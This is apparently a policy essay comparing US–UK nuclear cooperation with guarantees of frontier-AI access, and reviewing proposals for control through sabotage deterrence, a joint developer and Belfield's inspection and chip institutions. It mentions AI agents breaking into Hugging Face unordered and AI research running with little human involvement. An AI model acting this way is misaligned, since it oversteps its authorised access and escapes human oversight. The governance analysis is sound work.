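Britain began its atomic programme before the McMahon Act became law, which is evidence against the simple account that Congress forced it to build a bomb. Attlee's government announced an atomic research establishment in October 1945. In December, more than seven months before the Act, it approved a reactor and a separation plant, at a cost of about £20 million, to make enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year.

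According to Arneson, Britain's plan for plutonium reactors also made American officials doubt whether to share the technology at all, because an enemy could easily attack Britain in a future war.

Britain formally decided to make a bomb on 8 January 1947, a week after the Act took effect. Attlee later explained that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation, and that NATO did not yet exist. His foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had said at a meeting the previous October that he did not want any successor to be "talked at" by an American secretary of state as he had just been. The official historian, Margaret Gowing, thought the decision had "emerged" from general assumptions about what a great power must possess.

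An American offer of 1949 is the best test of these explanations. The United States proposed to make bombs available to Britain sooner than Britain could build its own if Britain cut back its programme. If the cut-off had been Britain's main reason for building, the offer should have been attractive. Britain refused because it believed a first-class power could not depend on others for such a weapon. It suggested a compromise, but the talks collapsed after the police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union.

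The cut-off probably strengthened the case for a British bomb and certainly made the work harder, but Britain would very likely have built one anyway.

### Whether Britain's success reopened the door

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. The test did little to restore cooperation with the United States, because the Americans tested a hydrogen device four weeks later and the congressional committee on atomic energy saw little to gain from the British. An amended US Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and an agreement in 1955 allowed only limited exchanges.

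The larger change came in the autumn of 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October. During Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's visit to Washington three weeks later, President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the 1946 Act. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, so it cannot explain the promise. Eisenhower had called the Act a "terrible piece of legislation" years earlier. The historian John Baylis, citing British officials, reports that many American scientists, officials and politicians agreed and worked with their British counterparts to get it repealed.

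British success mattered more in Congress. Eisenhower wanted discretion to cooperate with all NATO allies, but Congress limited exchanges of weapons data to countries that had made "substantial progress" of their own. Sputnik had made such exchanges possible, but only Britain qualified, because of its tests. The condition also gave other allies a reason to build bombs, even though the law was meant to limit their spread.

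The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 soon brought benefits. At a meeting that August the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British seven, and the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that some British advances would be useful to the United States. One British scientist estimated that Britain had gained two years of knowledge. An American-derived warhead cut the cost of one British bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. In 1959 an amendment let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads, as Macmillan told the Commons (Hansard, *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*).

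The agreement commits each side to less than its reputation suggests. Its text, in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), obliges each side to share only if it judges that doing so will promote its own security without unreasonable risk. Neither side may transfer a complete weapon, and either could end the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, with a year's notice.

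In practice, American support depended on what Britain contributed. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a memo saying that when Britain stopped testing between 1963 and 1971, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters". The treaty was in force throughout that period. In the 1980s, British officials still worried that the United States might cut them off. The two governments extended the agreement indefinitely in November 2024. The U.S. Code still forbids such exchange with other countries by default.

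### American custody in NATO

The United States offered other allies nuclear protection without giving them the weapons. Under the 1958 law, American warheads abroad stayed in American custody unless war broke out. Britain also accepted this arrangement for American bombs that its air force was to carry until it had enough of its own. The Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, the subject of *A matter of joint decision*, set out how the two governments would consult before using those weapons or American forces based in Britain. American bombs remain at bases in several European NATO countries, where allied aircraft could carry them if the US president released them.

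The AI equivalent would be an encrypted copy of a model in an allied data centre, with an American company holding the key. A locked bomb can still deter an attack because the enemy has to assume that somebody will unlock it, whereas a hospital that needs to repair its software can't use the model until the company unlocks it.

### South Korea in the 1970s

An ally that stops believing a guarantee may seek its own weapons, as South Korea did in the 1970s. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme and negotiated to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Washington warned him that he was putting the alliance and American finance for nuclear power stations at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976,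 though some weapons-related work seems to have continued for a few years.

The pressure worked because South Korea still depended on the remaining American troops. A threat to end their protection would not have moved Park if he had considered that protection worthless. The same kind of dependence would let Washington ask an ally to give up a national AI programme in return for access, and an ally that agreed would find the next demand harder to refuse.

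### What an AI guarantee could promise

A state could promise an ally continued access to its models, help against AI-enabled attacks, or restraint in using its own systems. The United States could keep one of these promises while breaking another.

A promise of continued access would be more believable if Congress wrote it into law, since a president can ignore a predecessor's memorandum, as happened with the Hyde Park paper. A statute could exempt named allies from emergency orders like the one of June 2026, or require the president to renew any cut-off after a few days. The United States could also allow a copy of the model weights at a secure allied site, with a key that keeps working for a year after any dispute begins. This would give the ally time to adapt, but the United States would have to accept a greater risk of theft.

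The recipient would notice a complete cut-off within minutes. It might miss a gradual decline in quality, such as a developer serving foreign customers a weaker version under the same name. Suppose a ministry gives the model a fresh set of similar test tasks each month, and the success rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent. With about 300 tasks a month, the ministry would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the drop from chance variation, if it accepted a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. It would need about 6,500 tasks a month to detect a fall of two points. It should also compare its results with an American user's, because the developer may have degraded the service for everyone.

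No test of this kind can detect a better model that the developer has shown only to American agencies. An ally could learn about such a model only if the agreement required Washington to disclose it or if someone leaked its existence.

**Help against cyberattack.** The United States would promise to warn an ally about software flaws that American models had found, supply fixes, and perhaps run a restricted model on the ally's networks during an attack. The ally would not need access to the model itself. The promise is fairly believable where both countries use the same software, because an unrepaired flaw in a British bank can also hurt American firms. It would be more believable if joint teams were already working inside the ally's agencies. A promise to send help after an attack begins is less believable, because American networks may be under attack at the same time.

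A state would usually breach such a guarantee by not telling its ally about a security flaw it knew of. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a flaw in Windows. The NSA had found the flaw and kept it secret for its own use until its attack code was stolen. The agency then warned Microsoft, which issued a repair two months before the attack, but many hospital computers had not installed it. If the code had not leaked, Britain might never have learned that its closest ally knew of the flaw. An ally could ask for a joint committee to review which flaws each side is withholding, but intelligence agencies would resist it.

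**Restraint.** The United States could promise not to use its best systems to spy on an ally, break into its networks or manipulate its politics. It could also promise to consult the ally before using them against others, as the Quebec Agreement required for the bomb. Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, so that clause worked at least once, but it lasted less than five years.

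This is the least believable of the three promises, because allies have long spied on one another and a good intrusion leaves little evidence. An explosion would have revealed a breach of the Quebec promise, but someone whose account an AI system has hacked may never find out, or may blame another country. Letting officials from both countries inspect records of how agencies use the models would help, but only for systems that the United States had declared.

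### Leicht's argument about middle powers

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Cut Off* that middle powers cannot count on buying frontier AI the way they buy software. He sees Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos to selected partners as the start of a trend with three causes. Developers will restrict dangerous capabilities and tighten access to prevent distillation. Computing power is scarce, so each new customer takes capacity from another, whereas Microsoft could sell one more software licence at almost no cost. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will be tempted to use that control in trade and other disputes.

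He expects new models to reach American security agencies first, then trusted American defenders, then well-vetted companies. By the time everyone else gets full access, the next model will already be lined up for the same staged release. He thinks cheaper computing does not solve this, because it lowers the price of last year's capabilities while the newest ones keep getting more expensive.

The best reply is that developers need revenue. Leicht himself says they must recover their research costs within about six months, before rivals copy a model. They therefore have a reason to sell quickly to anyone who can pay, and a bank in Frankfurt can pay as much as one in Chicago. Scarce computing power raises the price for both, but does not by itself favour the American bank. Competition also helps, as when OpenAI offered Europeans a cyber model while Anthropic was still negotiating. Most offices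 can do their work with a six-month-old model, and open-weight models usually provide one.

This reply is persuasive about ordinary commercial use. It is much weaker for defenders, who need the newest model in the months when access is most restricted, and it does not hold for anyone when the American government has forbidden the sale. The June order supports Leicht on that last point, because it stopped a willing seller from continuing to supply willing customers.

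His main remedy is to trade electricity for access. An ally would offer American companies cheap energy for data centres, and the companies would commit by contract to always provide it with frontier models. If they broke that commitment, the ally could cut the power and leave them with an expensive, useless building. If Washington ordered them to break it, the companies would lobby against the order.

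The ally's threat to keep the site idle is weaker in a short crisis than in a long dispute. At the $30 billion per gigawatt estimated for Abu Dhabi, a 200 MW site costs about $6 billion. If that cost is spread over five years, 18 idle days waste roughly $60 million, which is a modest sum for a large AI company and would deter it much less than criminal penalties at home. Lobbying also takes longer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had. The deal would work better against a developer that wanted to move scarce computing power to American customers, because the ally could keep the site idle for years, although it would lose whatever services ran there.

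Besides this bargain, Leicht wants allies to secure their data centres, so that American companies can safely run models there, and to keep some ability to build for themselves.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Britain knew how to make a bomb but still had to build reactors and a separation plant, and it needed almost seven years from the first approval to the first test. The United States could therefore share designs and still leave most of the work to its ally, but an ally that receives a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Computing power is a better counterpart to fissile material than weights are, since both are scarce and hard to make.

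AI can also be used without being possessed, which was never true of nuclear weapons. Washington can let an ally use a model every day without handing over the weights. This makes it easier to be generous, but leaves the ally with less if access is cut off. British scientists came home in 1946 with much of what they had learned at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, whereas an engineer who has only used a model over a network has not learned how to train one.

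**Private ownership.** The 1946 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of American fissile material and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Presidents could therefore promise Britain things that their own government owned. When the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to buy, in 1962, President Kennedy could offer Polaris missiles instead. Frontier AI models, however, belong to private companies. The government can forbid these companies to serve an ally, but it cannot as easily compel them to serve one or stop them from retiring a model. A guarantee of access would need contracts with the developers as well as a treaty. Companies that earn money abroad do give allies a commercial lobby in Washington, which Britain lacked in 1946.

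A warhead design from 1958 remained useful for many years, but a frontier model may lose its lead in six months. Two generations of models could therefore pass during the year's notice in the 1958 agreement. A promise to supply a named model would soon be worthless, so the guarantee would instead have to limit how far the ally lags behind American users, for example by promising each new model within 30 days of its release to American companies. Washington could still easily break that promise by leaving the old model running and delaying the next. But the damage from a cut-off would also fade sooner if open-weight models catch up.

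No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so allies have had to judge the American guarantee by troops, exercises and speeches. Banks, hospitals and ministries use AI every day, so a cut-off would hurt an ally immediately, even in peacetime, and the United States could threaten one in a dispute over tariffs. Daily use also lets an ally see whether a promise of access is being kept. Years of reliable service would give it some reason to trust the promise, but less reason to expect access in an emergency, when American agencies might want the same model and chips.

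## Proposals for lasting control: deterrence, a joint developer, an international agency

Under a security guarantee, one state keeps frontier AI and its allies have to trust its promises. Three proposals are meant to be more durable. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Researchers linked to Oxford want middle-sized states to build frontier models together. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would combine inspections and a chip treaty with a joint project led by the United States. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to far less. The United States and China had promised to talk, and Britain was planning a G20 pact for 2027.

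### Who holds the most capable AI

Much of this debate concerns superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. The US government uses the term "Super Intelligence" to mean something else.

If one state has a long lead, its developers have time to test each system properly, because no rival is about to overtake them. This argument assumes that rivals will accept second place. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

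The chief danger may come from within the leading state. A government usually needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out its orders, and some of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI did much of their work, a president or the head of an AI company could act with the consent of far fewer people. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns that a government could use a national AI project to undermine democracy. He notes that the US government paid for much of the Manhattan Project through an account it hid from the vice-president, the cabinet and Congress.

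A Stimson Center commentary finds a milder form of the problem in the restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5, which let a few companies and American agencies decide who may use the best models. Courts and Congress can limit this kind of power, but only if they know what a company or agency is doing.

Two rivals can each stop the other from dominating as long as they stay close in strength. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that fully automated its AI research could quickly turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Fear of this gives both sides a reason to race and perhaps to strike first. Other countries would have to rely on one of the two for their AI.

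An allied group could share the costs, and its leader would need the support of several governments before doing anything drastic. Belfield thinks this would make an adversary less afraid of a surprise attack. He assumes that the other members have some influence, which is doubtful if the United States supplies the chips, the sites and the security. The main danger is that the strongest member uses its partners' money and talent for its own ends.

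An international body that included rival states could in principle reassure each of them about what the others were building. This assumes that great powers would admit its inspectors or, in a stronger version, hand over their AI systems. If they handed over the systems, nobody outside the body could check what it did with them, and a state that took control of the body would also gain their capabilities. Belfield would limit an international agency to setting standards, inspecting and sharing benefits. He calls a joint American and Chinese developer "neither feasible nor desirable" because of espionage and theft.

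### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

Their argument starts from what superintelligence could do for a state that had sole control of it. AI systems working as scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than any rival could respond, perhaps including defences that made nuclear deterrence useless. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, either outcome threatens rivals, so they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

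Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rival states also have the means to stop a frontier AI project. Frontier data centres are large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile. A rival could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the site. If every government expects this, the threat alone may discourage them from rushing to build superintelligence. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026 confirmed that data centres are vulnerable, although Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a training run.

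MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A rival would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, so deterrence would not depend on retaliation or on knowing who had carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The earlier essay, Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, was less careful, and said Washington should make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

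Under one proposal, governments would keep the standoff stable by agreeing on a series of escalating responses, discussing which activities would trigger them, building data centres away from cities and eventually allowing inspections.

Jason Ross Arnold, another of their critics, objects that states cannot see a rival's progress clearly and that a sudden advance could surprise them. David Abecassis (not the Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford blueprint) thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, which leaves time to act. But a rival can use that time only if it notices that the recursion has started. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether people or AI systems are directing the research. Inspections would reveal more, but they need the consent of the government under suspicion.

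The threshold is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is too vague to serve as one, but they think a recursion is specific enough and that some ambiguity is useful. For example, American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

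This comparison has limits, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a company that lets AI do a little more of its research each month may not know that it has crossed a limit set by the Chinese government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) told the prime minister in November 2026 that AI improving itself without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*.

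Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, while an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. Their reply is fair if governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" the race, which could make governments quicker to attack.

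*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to harden their projects in ways that look like escalation. But the isolated networks and vetted staff that stop Chinese spies from copying an American model also keep saboteurs out. A developer could protect its weights and leave its cooling plant exposed, but Iran as well as China could then sabotage the plant.

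Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because giving up a project leaves the state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose success would be worth ten times the cost of the project, and failure would lose only that cost. The state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If success means dominating every rival, as MAIM assumes, the gain is far more than tenfold, and sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed to deter the state.

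Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow such a state, raise its costs and steer it towards less risky methods. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that threats would deter the state. MAIM is much more convincing as a prediction that governments will spy on each other's largest AI projects and prepare to attack them than as a plan for keeping the peace.

### The Oxford blueprint for a joint developer

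Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry more about dependence than about war. They write for "bridge powers", states that have good engineers, data and some computing power but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. They do not name any members. The founding members would set the terms, and other countries could take part more loosely as research partners.

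The first difficulty is getting those states to commit. Stanford FSI warns that Washington might treat an independent group as a threat to its security and use bilateral deals to undermine it. Britain, which tests American models before release, would have more to lose from such a quarrel than a country with no special access.

Members of the joint project would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and could receive access in proportion. One model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, so governments would not have to agree on every decision.

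The proposed partnership would rely on machines that Europe has or plans. These include Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips; a French supercomputer due in 2026; and five of the EU's planned "gigafactories" by 2027. The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than its number of members. Separate sites could share some of the training, but this is slower. In an experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model across sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

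Under the proposal, the partnership could rent computing power at first but should stop relying on foreign-owned machines as soon as possible. The plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them American, as a note in the paper acknowledges. BIS, which licenses US chip exports, could therefore stop a new site from opening.

The proposal for a joint developer would let the founders decide how to control the model weights. They could license the models, run them centrally or publish them; the proposal assumes licences for illustration. A member that could use the models only through an account would depend on the host country much as it now depends on the United States, but giving every member a copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

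The proposal sets no date for founding the partnership or finishing a first model. It says pooled computing power could probably support frontier models "in the next few years", and urges governments to act quickly because costs are rising.

Their cost projections already looked low in November 2025. They assumed that the cost of a leading training run would grow 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a leading cluster 1.9-fold. According to a note, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while they projected $1.15 billion. The projections also exclude researchers' pay and cover only one run or cluster, though a leading developer may pay for several in a year.

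Spending has since grown much faster than a pooled European budget could easily follow. The blueprint forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that those four companies invested $410 billion that year and planned about $725 billion for 2026. The €20 billion in EU commitments that the blueprint relies on is about 3 per cent of the 2026 total, though not all of that total is for AI. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost more than $30 billion, compared with the $20.6 billion that the blueprint projects for the leading cluster of 2028, although the Abu Dhabi price probably includes the buildings.

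The partnership could still train a good model. One gigafactory with 100,000 Nvidia B200s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need about 65 days to complete the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. Keeping up would be much harder, because Belfield thinks a leading training run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would take all five gigafactories about 14 years.

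Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers cannot match American spending. They want these countries to focus instead on more efficient methods and on reliability, and cite DeepSeek as proof that a developer can get close to the frontier for less. But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so a partnership that ended up six months behind the frontier would have spent tens of billions of dollars on a model similar to one its members could have downloaded.

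Members would be assured of a next version that no foreign government could withhold. This would matter more if Beijing restricts the export of Chinese models, as its October proposal would allow. They would also gain trained engineers and data centres, even if their models fell behind.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wants governments to know about every frontier training run and to be able to stop an unsafe one. He begins with national regulation of runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold he expects to rise. A company planning such a run would have to tell its government, protect the weights, report how its data centres are used and share its test results. Later, it might need permission before training or release. He bases the threshold on computation because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone could already steal it.

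An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then make these national rules consistent and check that governments enforced them. It would also promote access to AI and its benefits. Belfield expects it to grow slowly out of cooperation between national testing institutes. The nuclear agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

The third institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need few signatures to work. A state that broke the rules could keep its old chips but would soon fall behind without new ones.

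Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. It would start with a pilot and build larger clusters if the pilot succeeded.

The threshold connects all four. Suppose a Japanese company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s about three months. The company notifies its regulator and submits a risk assessment. The agency checks that Japan applies the common standard and may inspect the data centre. As long as Japan passes, the company can keep importing chips. Once the partnership is established, it gets the newest chips first, so the company would probably have to join it to train anything larger.

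The same threshold is also a weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with about a tenth of the computing power at which Belfield sets his limit, but was only five months behind the frontier in short hacking tasks. The computing power needed for a given skill also keeps falling, and Egan estimates that it falls to an eighth in two years. A threshold that rises with the frontier would catch the newest models but miss more and more of those that reach the same skills with less computing power. Belfield says that his scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

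His methods for finding cheats are more detailed than those in the other proposals. Six companies could report sales of advanced chips to a common registry, and inspectors could check the entries at random. A secret three-month run of 10^26 operations would need 30,000 H100s. If those were missing from a national stock of a million, a random check of 100 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

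Timed signals, which the Diffusion Rule also suggested, could show roughly where a chip is. If a chip were smuggled from Europe to China, its reply would arrive about 70 milliseconds late, because the signal would travel an extra 7,000 kilometres each way at the speed of light in fibre. Belfield puts the delay at a few microseconds, so the test is easier than he suggests.

Neither check would catch a company using registered chips for a secret training run. To detect this, an auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with undeclared work, though the auditor would still have to find out what the work was.

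Belfield also discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without one. BIS cannot now switch off chips after delivery, so these chips would remove an important limit on American power. A ministry that bought them to gain independence would depend on whoever issued the certificates. In another version, the chips would not start a large training run until several governments had approved it, which would give each government a veto.

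Belfield ranks his partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and the ranking on misuse seems generous. He expects the clusters to be in the United States, with American agencies running security and the US government taking the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but the United States would keep the clusters and probably the model weights. Britain was in a similar position in 1946, when the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it.

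The partnership could give allies access over a network or send model weights to licensed organisations in their countries. Licensed copies would better protect allies against a cut-off, unless they ran on chips that needed an American certificate.

Over time, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership. Belfield acknowledges that this could cut the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and wants Congress and the courts to supervise the partnership. But a president who controlled the only project could do far more damage than one who had to deal with several competing companies.

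China would probably be outside both the agency and the partnership. Belfield hopes the partnership could reassure Beijing by sharing test results and allowing some inspections, but an agency that did not cover Chinese data centres could not reassure Washington in return. The first steps have also weakened since he wrote in 2024. The American review of new models is voluntary, and the US testing centre is underfunded, so it can do less than he hoped to help write common standards.

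### Who joins, who controls and who checks

| Question | Deterrence by sabotage | Oxford blueprint | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join? | Any state able to disrupt a rival's project | Middle-sized states that accept the founders' terms | US allies, probably without China |
| Where are the weights? | With each country's own developers | The founders decide | At American sites, perhaps with licensed copies in allied states |
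| Who can switch the system off? | A rival, by damaging it | The partnership or the host state | The US government, and whoever issues the chips' certificates |
| How would others find cheating? | Espionage, later inspections | The authors propose no inspectorate | Chip registry, usage reports, audits and model tests |

The blueprint would help most a country that fears losing access, but it would not restrain American or Chinese developers. Belfield's institutions could restrain developers in many countries if the US government agreed to inspections of American companies and shared decisions it can now make alone. Deterrence is the easiest of the three to start and the hardest to control because it requires no agreement.

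The proposals could also be combined. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspections only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage would provide that pressure. Belfield would rather offer chips as a reward, and suggests that even China could buy advanced chips under his agreement if it provided verifiable assurances. That would require the United States to give up part of its chip controls in exchange.

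### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they did.

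A channel for communicating about incidents could be useful even if the governments agree on nothing else. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American operation, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. The dialogue would also be an obvious place to discuss which kinds of AI research each side considers intolerable.

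But the announcement did not create inspectors, limit what either country may build, or end the dispute over access. Shortly before the summit, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China, Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Seven weeks after the summit, BIS restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies abroad.

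### Britain's plan for a G20 pact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, announced at the United Nations in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then applied.

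He gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under the compact, people should remain in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well developers manage those risks, and the public should benefit. AISI was to propose technical standards before the G20 leaders met near Miami in December 2026.

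Burnham's presidency and intentions are public, but the content of the pact is not. Enikos, relaying a Politico report from early December, writes that few people know what form it will take. One person familiar with the talks described a "coalition of the willing", which could go ahead without every G20 member. British officials distinguish between technical standards, which AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Independent assessment would help detect cheating only if the assessors had access to unreleased models. AISI's experience in September showed how easily a government can lose that access.

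In September the G20's technology ministers, including those of Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the "Carolina Principles", an American text that asks governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. Eastland reports that the principles are not binding and that leaders were due to adopt them at the December summit. The principles do not rule out Burnham's standards, but they would make a new inspection agency difficult to propose. A G20 text also does not necessarily commit Washington. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration on AI and other matters.

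The timetable is slow for a technology that Burnham says is approaching a tipping point. The December summit was not expected to have a separate session on technology. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, told Politico that officials usually settle the outline of an agreement at meetings between December and March. Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late.
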